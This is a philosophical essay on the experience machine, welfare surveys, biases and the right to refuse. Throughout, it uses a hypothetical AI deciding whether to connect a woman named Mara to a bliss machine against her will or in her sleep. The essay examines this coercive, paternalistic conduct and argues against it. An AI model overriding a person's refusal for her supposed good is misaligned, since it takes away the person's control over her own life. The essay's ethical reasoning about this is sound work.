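The freebie problem limits what an AI can infer from Rowland's result about Mara, who would have to give up a great deal of pleasure to stay outside. For her case, we need to know how people weigh reality against pleasure. Rowland suggests that many people think both are good for a person but that a large amount of pleasure outweighs contact with reality. This would explain why 90 percent chose reality for Boris when he had to give up nothing for it, but only 45 percent did when he had to give up a lot. It would also explain why De Brigard's students preferred the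 machine to prison much more often than they preferred it to Monaco.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly suggests that people who answer these questions are calculating what they would gain and lose. He thinks this explains why different stories produce such different answers. He also complains that the main experiments offered only two options, so respondents couldn't say that they didn't know or that the choice was hard. If half of them pick the machine, we can't tell whether people disagree sharply or most find the two options nearly equal.

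### Wanting reality for the sake of pleasure

A hedonist may also be able to explain the refusals without blaming the survey, by using Silverstein's claim that the pursuit of pleasure shapes all our desires. Being wrong about the world usually leads to disappointment, so a person who seeks pleasure will learn to care about the truth. Eventually she may want the truth even where it brings her no pleasure, much as a miser who first wanted money for what it could buy comes to want it for itself. On this account, Mara's refusal comes from a habit that normally serves her happiness but works against it here.

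The Encyclopedia replies that the refusals are a counterexample. If people always pursued the greatest pleasure, they would enter the machine, and most say they wouldn't. To save the theory, its defenders have to appeal to unconscious desires for which they have no proof. This is a good reply to the claim that every choice aims at pleasure, but it doesn't fully answer the claim that pleasure shaped the desires from which we now choose. For example, a miser may refuse to spend money on anything enjoyable even if pleasure shaped his desire for money.

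That weaker claim is very hard to test, because people who valued reality because it was good for them would also learn to avoid false beliefs and refuse the machine. It would be easier to test the more modest suggestion that some people refuse partly to avoid the distress of plugging in. Researchers could vary how unpleasant entry would be. Until somebody does, the idea that this distress has much effect on the answers is only a guess.

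The Encyclopedia reports that 53 percent of Hindriks and Douven's respondents accepted the pill, while only 29 percent accepted a briefly described version of the machine. The difference may arise because people who take the pill stay in contact with reality. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes, and the experiment changed both at once. Nearly half of the respondents refused the pill too. They can't have been worried about living in a false world, but they may have disliked the idea of drugs or wanted their feelings to fit what was happening to them.

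Inglis (2021) asked about wireheading more directly, though she didn't offer it to the respondents themselves. She asked people at a Chinese university about a world in which *every* sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high, with no virtual reality. Only 5.3 percent thought this was a good future that we should try to bring about. Inglis took the result as evidence against hedonism. But people can think a future is bad because it contains no art, or because nobody in it helps anybody else, without thinking that anyone in it is badly off.

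### Whether the answers are about welfare

The same difficulty affects the studies of individual lives. The Encyclopedia doubts that people can set their moral concerns aside just because Nozick asks them to, any more than jurors can set aside what they are told to ignore. By common-sense morality, entering the machine is self-indulgent. Even a utilitarian who thinks only happiness matters should stay outside as long as she can persuade two other people to enter. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that morality also distorts our judgement of lives that feel the same. The person in the real world writes a novel that others can read, and we may call her life better *for her* because we admire it. *Evaluating others' well-being* provides some independent support for this suspicion, citing earlier research in which people's moral judgements significantly affected how happy they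 took someone to be.

The two versions of Boris's story give a little evidence that moral approval isn't the main thing behind people's answers. In both versions, his real life is presumably more useful to others than his life in the machine. If moral approval were the main influence, most people should have chosen reality in Weijers's version as well as in Rowland's. But a slight majority chose the machine in Weijers's version, where it offered Boris much more pleasure. Moral approval could still have decided people's choices when the two lives were equally pleasant, since even a small preference can break a tie.

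It is harder to say what led people to refuse on their own behalf. When Weijers told respondents that everyone they loved had already entered a machine, he removed their main reason for wanting to stay in the world and their main duties to people in it. The rise of 26 points could reflect the loss of company, which affects their own good, or the loss of responsibilities, which need not affect it. An experiment could separate these by telling respondents that their friends will stay outside, where a perfect double of the respondent will look after them so well that nobody notices the difference. Respondents would then have no duties left but would still lose their friends. I don't know of anyone who has run this experiment.

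AEA RCT Registry (2023) describes a more realistic experiment planned by economists. A participant called Alex will receive two books on economics. He would much prefer copies with genuine handwritten notes from the authors to copies with fake ones, but neither he nor anyone else could ever tell them apart. Other participants decide how much of a surprise bonus Alex should give up, in amounts up to 50 dollars, for the genuine notes, both when he will learn which he has received and when he won't. Unlike the experience machine, this choice involves no tank, no familiar life to leave and no dependants. The participants also answer a question about the machine, which should show whether people who refuse it are also the ones who give up some of Alex's bonus for genuine notes.

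The economist Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, reports an experiment of this type, in which participants choose for others. Forty-two percent treated a person's welfare as independent of what he believed, 22 percent treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29 percent cared about both. Most participants therefore thought something besides a person's beliefs could matter to his welfare. That fits Rowland's result, and a duty to one's family can hardly explain it. But if the participants knew what the other person wanted, as in the registered plan, some may have chosen it because they thought he was entitled to have his wishes followed. Those participants' choices would fit the authority view and be weaker evidence of what they thought was good for him.

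Putting the different versions of the machine in order makes it easier to see what people will give up for reality.

| What respondents considered | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| A stranger's life, equally pleasant inside and outside | 90% |
| Nozick's 1974 offer to themselves | 84% |
| A brief version of the offer to themselves | 71% |
| A detailed offer to themselves in 2062 | 58% |
| Leaving a simulated life for an undescribed real one | 54% |
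| Leaving a simulated life for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| A stranger's life, much more pleasant inside | 45% |
| Leaving a simulated life for a very different real one | 41% |
| The offer in 2062, after friends and family have accepted theirs | 32% |
| Leaving a simulated life for prison | 13% |

The researchers asked different people different questions, so a gap of a few points between two rows isn't meaningful. But the top row is good evidence that most people think contact with reality makes a life at least slightly better for the person living it, and none of the biases discussed here explains that row very well. The evidence that reality is worth a great sacrifice of pleasure is much weaker. When Weijers asked what would be best for the person concerned and offered much more pleasure inside the machine, 58 percent of respondents chose reality for themselves and 45 percent chose it for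 Boris, a roughly even split that doesn't refute either hedonists or their critics.

An AI therefore shouldn't treat Mara's refusal as though 84 percent of humanity had independently confirmed it. It also can't use these surveys to fill in the percentages in the earlier probability example, because nobody knows which respondents would have been worse off in the machine. But neither imaginative resistance nor a duty to others explains her refusal. If she would still refuse after everyone she loved had gone in, her reason probably isn't their company either. The AI would then have better evidence than any of these surveys provides that she values reality for itself.

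## Whether discrediting the evidence weakens the right to refuse

Imagine that the experiments had gone much worse for people like Mara. Psychologists prove that people refuse the machine just as often when it would be good for them as when it would be bad, and that she is no exception. Her belief that she would be worse off inside would then be worthless as evidence. She could still defend her right to refuse with a short argument:

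1. The psychologists have shown that Mara's belief about her own welfare is unreliable.
2. Her authority to refuse does not rest on that belief being true.
3. If her authority does not rest on the belief being true, showing that the belief is unreliable does not weaken it.
4. So her authority to refuse survives.

We already reason like this about elections. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper seem to win a few extra votes just because of their position. An official who learns this might doubt that the winner was the voters' favourite, and he could shuffle the names next time, but his doubt doesn't entitle him to give the seat to the runner-up.

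Grill takes the same view of preferences in *Respect for what?*. He separates respect, which concerns a person's will, from care, which concerns her well-being. He says we can fairly criticise how someone formed a preference, but this criticism, "even if warranted, does not undermine our reasons for respect".

Critics can still object that error makes a refusal involuntary, that authority depends on good judgement after all, that our objection to paternalism is itself unreliable, or that the right gives way when enough is at stake.

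### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought an official may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. Feinberg turned this idea into a general doctrine, soft paternalism. It lets us stop people from harming themselves if their choice isn't voluntary enough, or hold them briefly while we find out whether it is.

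Most opponents of paternalism accept this much. But if status quo bias caused Mara's refusal, a critic could say she is like the man on the bridge, because she wants a good life and is rejecting one by mistake.

Unlike the man, who is wrong about the bridge, Mara isn't wrong about the machine. The official also leaves the man free to cross once he has heard the warning, but if the AI connects Mara, she will never get the chance to say that she meant her refusal. The AI can explain the suspected mistake and ask her again, as the official would have done with another minute to spare.

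*Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* (Grill 2010) presents a harder version of the bridge case. The person crossing is calm, intelligent and well informed about the bridge's general state, but she has misjudged its strength and will almost certainly die. Her choice is about as voluntary as choices get, yet Grill thinks we should stop her. Someone who believes in a strict right to refuse must either let her fall or say that a mistake this costly makes her choice involuntary. But if every costly mistake made a choice involuntary, the right would protect people only when they were correct.

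Feinberg's own answer was that the greater the risk, and the harder the harm is to reverse, the more voluntary a choice has to be before we must respect it. By this standard, we may stop the crosser. Grill objects that the standard indirectly brings back the person's welfare, since her welfare helps decide when we may ignore her choice. The standard also gives strange results. A carefully planned suicide is five times as risky as a game of Russian roulette with five players, so Feinberg would have to accept a much less voluntary choice from the players. Grill thinks we should instead ask how valuable the liberty at stake is.

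Whatever its faults, Feinberg's standard favours Mara. It is stricter about Nora's consent than about Mara's refusal, because entering the machine is for life, while Mara can change her mind tomorrow. The AI could answer that Mara loses a day of bliss for each day she stays outside, and will have lost all of it if she refuses until she dies, which is a reason to keep asking her.

### Getting the facts wrong

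According to *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care*, an autonomous refusal must meet conditions similar to those for valid consent. The patient has to decide intentionally, without controlling influence, and with enough understanding of what matters to the decision.

Savulescu and Momeyer (1997), in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, allow that an autonomous choice need not be rational, but they think it should rest on rational beliefs, because holding true beliefs promotes autonomy. They apply this to Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse life-saving blood transfusions. In reply, *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* examines the Witnesses' scriptural reasons and disputes that their beliefs are irrational.

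An AI that agreed with Savulescu and Momeyer would still have no right to connect Mara to the machine. They propose that doctors should help patients deliberate better, instead of just giving them information and leaving them to decide alone. If the AI thinks Mara is reasoning badly, it should discuss her reasoning with her and help her improve it.

In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor denies that false beliefs reduce autonomy at all. He gives the example of Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and thinks raccoons are a few inches long because he has only seen them in Disney cartoons. When Seamus meets normal-sized raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monstrous ones. He is wrong about raccoons but still directs his own actions, and Taylor argues that facts about raccoons can't settle whether someone is self-directed. False beliefs can still stop someone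 from consenting. For example, a woman who thinks that a biopsy only involves putting a tube down her throat has not consented to an incision.

If Taylor is right, errors undermine consent more than they undermine refusal. Nora agrees to let the AI do something to her, but if she has misunderstood what it will do, her agreement may not authorise it. Mara authorises nothing, so even if an error cancelled her refusal, the AI would still lack her consent.

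Some biases do produce factual errors. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* describes Betty, who has early cervical cancer and refuses an operation that would almost certainly cure her. She feels well and thinks people with cancer feel ill, so she doesn't believe the diagnosis, and racial prejudice makes her distrust her doctor, who is black. Because Betty is mistaken about her own body, someone should show her the evidence again, perhaps with a second doctor confirming it, and then ask what she wants.

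Understanding the words may not be enough. *Premature consent and patient duties* discusses a distinction between having been informed of something, which requires hearing and understanding it, and being informed of it, which also requires believing it. Betty has been informed that she has cancer, but she isn't informed of it because she doesn't believe it. People who read that the experience machine never fails, and still refuse in case it does, are in a similar position. The article notes that, on some matters, clinicians have to try to correct even a patient's firmly held false beliefs.

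The AI should make the same effort over facts about the machine. But it should not require Mara to believe that she would be better off inside before it counts her as informed. If it did, everyone who disagreed with it about what makes a life good would count as uninformed, and only people who agreed to go in would have the right to refuse.

### Keeping the mug

Status quo bias usually doesn't change a person's beliefs about the facts. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which one group of students received coffee mugs and said how much money they would take for them. Another group had no mugs and chose between a mug and various sums. The median value was $7.12 among the owners and $3.12 among the others, although both groups had the same options, to leave with a mug or with money.

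Suppose a typical owner turns down five dollars for her mug. If nobody had given her the mug, she would probably have preferred the money. The experimenter knows this and has good evidence that a bias explains her refusal. He still may not take the mug without her consent and leave five dollars in its place.

Her refusal is voluntary because she understands both options, the mug and the five dollars, and has said which she wants. It also isn't clear that she has made a mistake. Infante and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the gap between the two prices whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

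A lifetime of bliss matters much more than a mug, so Mara loses more by refusing it, but her refusal is no less voluntary. If status quo bias were enough to cancel a refusal, people would also lose the right to turn down operations, jobs and marriage proposals, since the bias presumably affects those decisions too.

Some psychological causes do take away the ability to decide. In *Re MB* (1997), the English Court of Appeal considered a pregnant woman who had agreed to a caesarean but panicked at the needle each time. The court held that her fear had temporarily left her without capacity. If Mara agreed to everything about the machine but froze whenever she saw the electrodes, the AI could cite this case. But the court asked whether the woman could use what she knew to make a decision, not whether fear of needles is a good guide to welfare. Panic had prevented her from weighing her options,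 whereas status quo bias only affects how much weight a person gives to each.

Voluntariness comes in degrees, and Grill thinks borderline cases are a serious problem for anyone who draws a sharp line. If there is a threshold, one tiny extra piece of information could turn an overwhelmingly justified intervention into an overwhelmingly unjustified one. He recommends that opponents of paternalism let a person's good count in favour of interfering to the extent that her choice falls short of being voluntary. This avoids the jump, but it means that a strong bias would somewhat weaken Mara's right.

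This concedes something to the debunkers, but less than they need. Suppose that the machine would be terrible for Mara and that only her attachment to the familiar keeps her out. Her refusal is correct, but it is no more voluntary than if the machine were wonderful. So a bias can weaken the right to refuse even when the person is right about her welfare, and a person can choose as voluntarily as anyone can while being wrong about it, as Grill's calm crosser is.

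### Valuing the wrong things

The AI might accept that Mara has her facts right and is choosing freely, but say that she shouldn't care so much about reality. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks which standard a paternalist uses when he calls someone's values mistaken. A doctor who transfuses a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is false applies an external standard. An internal standard comes from the patient herself, either from her most settled values or from those she would have if her outlook were more coherent or she could imagine her options better.

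His example is Mr R., a father of three who breaks his neck in a riding accident and will need a ventilator and a wheelchair for life. A few days later, with his mental capacity intact, he asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. But two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse, because the trauma has left Mr R. not himself.

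Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify because it protects what the person really values. A hedonist AI that dismisses Mara's interest in reality can't use that justification, because her settled values include living in the real world. It might be able to if, for example, she had said for twenty years that only feelings matter and then refused the machine in the week after a friend's funeral.

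Those facts would be an excellent reason to wait a month and ask her again, but they wouldn't show that her present answer had no force. In 2002 the High Court in London heard the case of Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down and wanted her doctors to switch off her ventilator. The judge found that she had the capacity to decide and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. If the intern's theory were enough to overrule a patient with capacity, any doctor who had known the patient in happier times could do so.

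### Lives that nobody has tried

The football referee's wrong decisions still stand, but he would probably lose his authority if we discovered that he couldn't see the far goal. His authority depends on his being good enough at making decisions. If Mara's authority also depends on how well she judges, the third step of her argument fails. She could be wrong about the machine and still keep her authority, but she would lose it if she were hopeless at judging such things.

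Someone who bases the right to refuse on its good effects has to take this seriously. *Utilitarianism and informed consent* (2014) argues from hedonistic utilitarianism that informed consent should take roughly the form it has in Western medicine. That kind of defence depends on how well patients' own decisions turn out, and so in part on how well they know their own interests. Patients know a good deal about their pain, their families and the risks they can live with, but Mara knows much less about decades of artificial bliss. If people have authority only because they know their own good best, that authority is weakest when someone offers them a life that nobody has tried.

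The critic is correct about that basis for the right to refuse. But Mara's ignorance of how she would fare is a reason to override her only if the AI knows better. When researchers test a new drug, neither the volunteers nor anyone else can say from experience whether it will suit them, yet nobody concludes that researchers may enrol people who decline. While nobody knows how Mara would fare, she can at least judge her attachment to her present life at first hand.

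The harder case is an AI that does know, which we can compare to a matchmaker. Suppose a woman turns down a suitor who has never been married. A matchmaker with records of ten thousand couples might predict far better than she could how happy they would be together. Yet we wouldn't let the matchmaker marry them against her will, however good the records were. The more natural explanation is that it's her life, since she may not be the better judge of how happy the marriage would be.

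This agrees with the grounds of authority that don't depend on knowledge, such as Feinberg's comparison between a person and a sovereign nation. Grill divides liberals into Kantians, who think people deserve respect because of their dignity, and Millians, who think that respecting people promotes their well-being. Millians, unlike Kantians, have to revise their view of Mara as evidence about her judgement comes in. People who accept both justifications will lose the Millian one and have to decide whether the Kantian one is enough.

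### Debunking the objection to paternalism

Critics could try to discredit other people's judgement instead of Mara's. Most people are sure it would be wrong to connect her while she sleeps, but perhaps that conviction also comes from a process that has little to do with the truth.

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have argued this about similar convictions. Most people would divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In a 2001 study, Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such dilemmas, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the dilemma involved harming someone up close. Greene argues that people are reacting to physical closeness, which makes no moral difference. Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), adds that our ancestors lived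 in small groups, where people could only hurt each other at close range, so we evolved strong feelings about pushing someone but not about flipping a switch to divert a trolley. Both conclude that these feelings shouldn't stop us from saving the larger number.

Neither was writing about paternalism, but one can construct a parallel argument about it. Nearly everyone who has overruled us for our own good was ignorant, bossy or self-interested. We learned to resent being overruled, and we still resent it when a philosopher tells us that this particular AI is trustworthy and always right. In the same way, readers worry that the experience machine will break down even when they are told it can't.

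The philosopher Selim Berker pointed out against Greene in 2009 that an argument of this kind has to show that people are reacting to something irrelevant. We can easily agree that the difference between a hand and a switch doesn't matter. But people who object to connecting Mara are reacting at least partly to her refusal, which matters a great deal on the authority view. A critic can't discredit their objection by assuming that her refusal is irrelevant.

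The objection doesn't seem to be about physical force either. Groll expected people to dislike Eleanor's ban on trans fats and Sabina's secret payment of Ernest's debts, though neither woman uses force. The theory about bossy meddlers does cover those cases, so it is the more serious challenge of the two. Researchers could test it by describing paternalists who are right 60, 90 or 100 percent of the time. If people's objections weakened as accuracy rose, we should suspect that they were worried about mistakes.

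This strategy also applies to the hedonist's own starting point, since evolution made pleasure attractive to us whether or not it is the only thing that is good for us. Singer thinks that impartial concern for everyone's welfare is less vulnerable, because evolution would have favoured concern for oneself and one's relatives. He may be right, but being impartial means counting Mara's welfare equally with other people's, and that doesn't show that we may promote it against her will.

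If critics managed to discredit the objection to paternalism, the right to refuse would be seriously weakened. But they would not need the experiments on the machine or any evidence that Mara is biased, and the same argument would also take the right away from a patient with excellent judgement.

### When the gain is very large

Some people believe in a right to refuse but think it can be outweighed. Grill supports their view with an unusual case. A performer is about to attempt a dangerous stunt, and her choice is fully voluntary. Stopping her would protect her health and remove a small risk to a passer-by. Neither benefit alone justifies interfering with her liberty, but the two together do. The performer may even agree that her own health is a good reason to stop her, and disagree only about how much the passer-by's safety matters. If the right to refuse is absolute, we have to ignore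 her health and let her go ahead, which Grill thinks is the wrong answer.

One could avoid this by giving a person's good some weight, perhaps only a little. But once the size of the benefit matters, so does its probability. The AI's estimate of that probability depends on how it interprets her refusal, so debunking the refusal as evidence matters again.

Suppose the stakes are higher for the AI in the earlier example, which started out undecided about whether the machine would be worse for Mara. There is now a gain of 200 units if the machine is better for her and a loss of 50 if it is worse.

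| What Mara's refusal is worth as evidence | Expected gain from connecting her | If the right gives way above 50 units | If the right gives way above 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable (80% chance the machine is worse) | 0 | Leave her out | Leave her out |
| Heavily biased (53%) | 67 | Connect her | Leave her out |
| Worthless (50%) | 75 | Connect her | Leave her out |

If a large enough gain could override Mara's right to refuse, a psychologist could change what the AI may do to her by publishing a paper about bias. That is an unattractive consequence, and it gives people who hold the authority view a reason to insist that no gain is large enough.

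The last row also shows a limit on what debunking can do. If Mara's refusal is worthless as evidence, the AI expects her to gain 75 units, as it did before it asked, and further studies of people's biases can't raise that figure. Such studies therefore can't override a right that gives way only above 100 units, though better information about the machine could. If the AI became certain that Mara would gain 200 units, it could connect her even on this stronger version of the right. An AI that started out as a convinced hedonist might also have expected a gain above 100 units before Mara said anything.

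### Mara's answer or the answer she would have given

A more subtle critic fully accepts the right to refuse, but says we have to respect what Mara would want without the bias rather than her actual answer. If she would then want the machine, he argues, connecting her is a way of respecting her.

Economists call working out what somebody would want without her errors "preference purification." Hausman, who supports it, counts status quo bias among the flaws to remove. Fumagalli argued that we can talk about informed preferences without supposing that there is a perfectly rational agent inside each of us. Even if that is right, the critic still needs there to be a definite answer to what Mara would choose without her errors, and needs that answer to be yes.

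Infante and colleagues use a story to show why there may be no such answer. In a cafeteria, Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows everything about how fruit affects his health and how much pleasure cake would give him, but this knowledge may not settle which he should choose. If it doesn't, he can follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front without any error in reasoning. Removing Joe's errors might therefore leave his habit unchanged.

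An idealized version of Mara might also prefer the real world if she started there and the machine if she started in the machine. In that case, the AI could not counter Mara's refusal by claiming that her idealized self would consent.

Purification does work in some cases. When companies sell identical electricity at different prices, we can assume that a customer on a needlessly expensive tariff would rather pay less, because everyone ranks the tariffs the same way. But people disagree about how to rank reality and bliss. Infante and colleagues discuss how economists measure welfare, and they deliberately leave aside how paternalistic governments should be. Their argument still removes the critic's easiest way to claim that he is only doing what Mara really wants.

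Grill thinks that both choices and preferences matter. If a man can't decide between two identical hummus wraps and takes the one on the left, swapping it for the other would be disrespectful even though he has no preference, so his choice matters by itself. Preferences matter even when the choice is ours. If we are lending a friend a jacket for a hike and know that she always prefers a fashionable one to a windproof one, we have some reason to lend her the fashionable one, even though she will be colder.

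He gives extra weight to what he calls true preferences, which are preferences a person already has that the world could satisfy together. When two preferences conflict, the one she would sacrifice more for counts as true. Someone who would pay five dollars to eat her cake and seven to keep it truly prefers to keep it. This test requires much less than perfect information, and it adds no new preferences. Even someone who wants to stay indoors because of an imaginary storm can have a true preference for staying in, since she can in fact do so.

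Grill treats choices based on false hopes differently. In a variation on Mill's bridge, a man runs onto the bridge because he thinks that is the only way to save his family, when in fact nothing can save them. He would give his life for them, but that preference can't be satisfied, so Grill sets it aside and considers what else the man wants, which includes staying alive. More controversially, Grill applies this reasoning to Jehovah's Witnesses who hope to live forever in an earthly paradise. He thinks nothing can satisfy that hope and that without it many Witnesses would prefer recovery. He concludes that doctors have *some* reason to transfuse them against their choice.

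On this view, a debunker could weaken the case for respecting certain refusals but would have trouble doing so with Mara's. She has chosen to stay out and prefers to, even though she is giving up an enormous amount of pleasure. Her preference for living in the real world can be satisfied, unless she is already in a machine. Her choice matches both her preferences and her true preferences. To find a conflict, the debunker would have to imagine a Mara with other values or a different history, and it isn't obvious why that Mara's preferences should override the actual Mara's choice.

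Grill thinks stronger reasons can outweigh the reasons for respecting somebody, so his view protects Mara less securely than the authority view does. But under his view, the AI still can't describe connecting her as a form of respect.

### People who will not leave

Lena has spent her whole life in an experience machine. The AI tells her so, describes the world outside and offers to disconnect her. She understands all of this and refuses to leave. Some of De Brigard's students gave the same answer. Their answers, together with refusals to enter the machine, are among the main reasons to suspect status quo bias.

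This inference seems to follow from the difference between a claim and a demand, though none of the writers discussed here draws it. Suppose Lena and Mara have the same tastes and face the same two lives. If Mara thinks life outside the machine would be better for someone like her, and Lena thinks life inside would be, they can't both be right, unless their attachments to their present lives affect which life is better for each of them. Someone who treats their refusals as evidence has to explain the conflict, and bias is the obvious explanation.

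Their demands don't conflict. Mara demands that nobody put her in the machine and Lena demands that nobody take her out, so the AI can do as both ask. A right to refuse protects people who won't enter as well as people who won't leave, so we should expect both to stay where they are, which is the pattern that makes their answers look unreliable as evidence. The more clearly the experiments show that people prefer to stay where they are, the less we can learn from a refusal about which life is better, but this doesn't weaken the right to refuse.

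The right to refuse depends on what people decide, including when they decide to change. A critic could object that it always keeps people where they started, and so may be only status quo bias. But the right also protects someone inside the machine who asks to come out while her operators insist on keeping her there for her own good. And someone who merely favoured the status quo would object to Nora's going in, while a defender of the right to refuse would not.

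The two cases aren't perfectly alike, because Mara only needs the AI to do nothing, while somebody has to keep Lena's machine running. A right to refuse doesn't usually include a right to other people's help, so the operators might be entitled to wake Lena if the electricity ran short. But they couldn't wake her simply because they thought reality would be good for her. This will bother people who believe contact with reality is a great good, since the right that protects Mara's contact with reality also allows Lena to do without it.

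The right to refuse the machine doesn't settle whether connecting would be good for the person who refuses. A hospital can respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood without endorsing her reading of scripture, and an AI can respect Mara's refusal without concluding that anything is wrong with the machine. It can tell her that she is making a mistake and make the same offer next year. A hedonist who is horrified at the idea of connecting her in her sleep doesn't have to doubt his hedonism, because his horror may be entirely about what the AI would be doing to her. If every country made it a crime to connect people against their will and most of the machines went unused, that would show only that most people had refused, not that connecting would have been bad for them.

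## People who never refused, or whose wishes change

On the authority view, Mara's refusal to enter an experience machine and Lena's refusal to leave one settle what the AI may do to them. But if parents ask the AI to raise their newborn in a machine, there is no decision of hers to respect, so somebody has to work out whether that life would be good for her.

### Infants and others who cannot decide

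Like Carl's surrogate, the guardians of a baby such as Crisp's Polly have to decide based on what is good for her. Because Mara had refused, the AI could leave the dispute about hedonism open, but Polly's guardians have to take a side, or at least decide how to act while unsure.

The surveys are only a little help to Polly's guardians. Rowland's results suggest that Polly loses something, but many refusals seem to depend on attachments that a baby has hardly begun to form. A desire theorist can't consult Polly's wishes about reality, because she has none yet, and the life her guardians choose will shape the wishes she later forms.

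Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so adults must not close off choices that a child will later be entitled to make. This rules out connecting Polly for life with no exit. Her parents could reply that the AI will wake her at eighteen and ask whether she wants to stay connected. She would then be in Lena's position, but the parents still need to know which childhood is better, because their choice will already have done much to settle her answer.

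Guardians shouldn't be too quick to conclude that an adult with a cognitive disability can't decide. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, uses Groll's distinction to separate supported from surrogate decision-making. In supported decision-making, helpers explain the options and help the person express a choice, which is then final. In surrogate decision-making, somebody else decides, even if she gives the person's wishes great weight. Many advocates believe that nearly everyone can decide with the right help. Barclay is less sure, and argues that using a surrogate sometimes shows more respect for people with the most severe disabilities. But an AI should at least try explaining the machine in simpler words, because the person's refusal is final if she can decide with help, while if she can't, a surrogate will weigh it against the bliss the machine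 offers.

A person's wishes may still weigh heavily. Barclay reports that a 2019 law in the Australian state of Victoria requires surrogates to give effect to a person's wishes unless this would cause her serious harm. If her ordinary life is decent, missing out on bliss doesn't seem like serious harm, so under such a rule she would probably stay out of the machine.

### People nobody has asked

The AI could avoid Mara's refusal by connecting her to the machine the night before it planned to make the offer. Groll considers the same move in medicine, and says that a doctor who operates on Bob before he learns that he needs a feeding tube still acts paternalistically. If refusals counted only once somebody had voiced them, anyone who wanted to overrule us would have a good reason not to ask. A defender of the authority view should therefore say that the decision belongs to Mara before she makes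 it, and that the AI has to ask her.

A confident prediction that someone would consent is no substitute for asking them. If the AI has studied a man called Idris and is 98 percent sure that he would accept, it should still ask him. A bank that is sure a customer would agree to a loan still has to get her signature, and Idris has much more at stake.

Suppose a driver is unconscious after a crash and the AI can save her life only by permanently connecting her to the machine. Doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies without their consent, and the AI would similarly have to work out what she would choose or, if it couldn't, what would be good for her. The surveys are a poor guide here because they compared life in the machine with other lives, whereas her alternative is death. Something she once said to a friend about the machine would be better evidence. If she had left a written refusal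 that covered this situation, the AI would already have her decision.

### People made inside, and people who don't know

Suppose engineers create Ada inside a simulated city, along with other conscious people for her to know. The engineers could not consult her before she existed. She also can't complain that a life outside would have been better for her, because without the simulation she would not have existed.

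Derek Parfit made this kind of puzzle famous, and Harman (2009) uses a version of it in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. A fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a child. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child and be much better prepared. Waiting would not be better for the first child, who would then never exist, but Harman takes it as uncontroversial that the girl should wait. The engineers likewise can't excuse every simulation by saying its inhabitants owe their existence to it. They have to ask which lives are worth creating, and Ada can't answer that for them in advance.

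Unless hedonism is true, the answer depends partly on whether Ada's companions are conscious and whether her beliefs are true. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that many beliefs of people in simulations might be true. For example, Ada's belief that there is milk in the fridge could be a correct belief about simulated milk. If so, she lacks much less than someone who is alone with imaginary friends. Once she can understand her situation, she has as much claim to run her life as anyone else, although she may have no body to leave with.

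The AI's obligations to people who don't know they are inside the machine depend partly on how they got there. If it connected Mara in her sleep, her refusal still stands, and the AI should tell her what it did and offer to let her out. Nora agreed to forget having entered, so telling her would break the agreement. As an adult, Polly has neither agreed nor refused. Asking her whether she wants to leave could harm her, though asking Mara whether she wanted to enter did not. The AI would have to tell Polly that her husband and children were never real, and she couldn't unlearn that if she would rather not have known.

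People at risk of an inherited disease such as Huntington's can decline a test because they already know there is something to find out. Polly doesn't know this, but the AI could ask her indirectly by putting De Brigard's question to the readers of her simulated newspaper, along with a question about whether they would want to be told. Her answers would not be a decision about her actual life, but they would be better evidence of what she would decide than anything the AI could learn from strangers.

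### Glad afterwards

Suppose the AI overrules Mara, tells her the truth ten years later, and finds that she is glad. If it could have predicted this, would that have justified connecting her?

Parents often justify their restrictions this way. In his essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin describes such restrictions as a parent's wager that the child will later see the wisdom of them, and he calls the hoped-for approval "future-oriented consent". Dworkin uses the idea to limit parents' power over children who can't yet judge for themselves, whereas the AI would use it to justify overruling an adult who can.

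Harman's main example of sound reasoning about future gladness is much more ordinary. One evening she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, and realised that if she worked she would be glad the next day. She would be glad because working was the better choice, so her expected gladness was a good reason to think she should work. But people can also be glad about a bad choice. Harman imagines a drug that leads you to make terrible choices and keeps you happy with them and glad that you took it.

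Harman also thinks that reasonable gladness can mislead. A woman who had a child at fourteen loves that child and doesn't wish she had waited, although she should have. Her love makes her preference reasonable now, but at fourteen she did not yet love the child and so did not have this reason. Harman lists four cases in which later gladness is not good evidence: it is unreasonable, it rests on misleading evidence, it comes from love for someone, or it comes from being unable to identify with the person one would have been otherwise. While Mara is deceived, her contentment rests on misleading evidence. After the AI tells her the truth, she may still be attached to people she has known for ten years and feel little connection with the woman she would have been outside.

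A hedonist may answer that Mara would be far gladder to be inside the machine than she would ever have been to stay out. Harman's example of Mary counts against comparing how glad she would be in each case. Mary can barely support her four children, and a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She shouldn't have a fifth, even though she would love the child and be more intensely glad of her choice than she will be if she stops at four.

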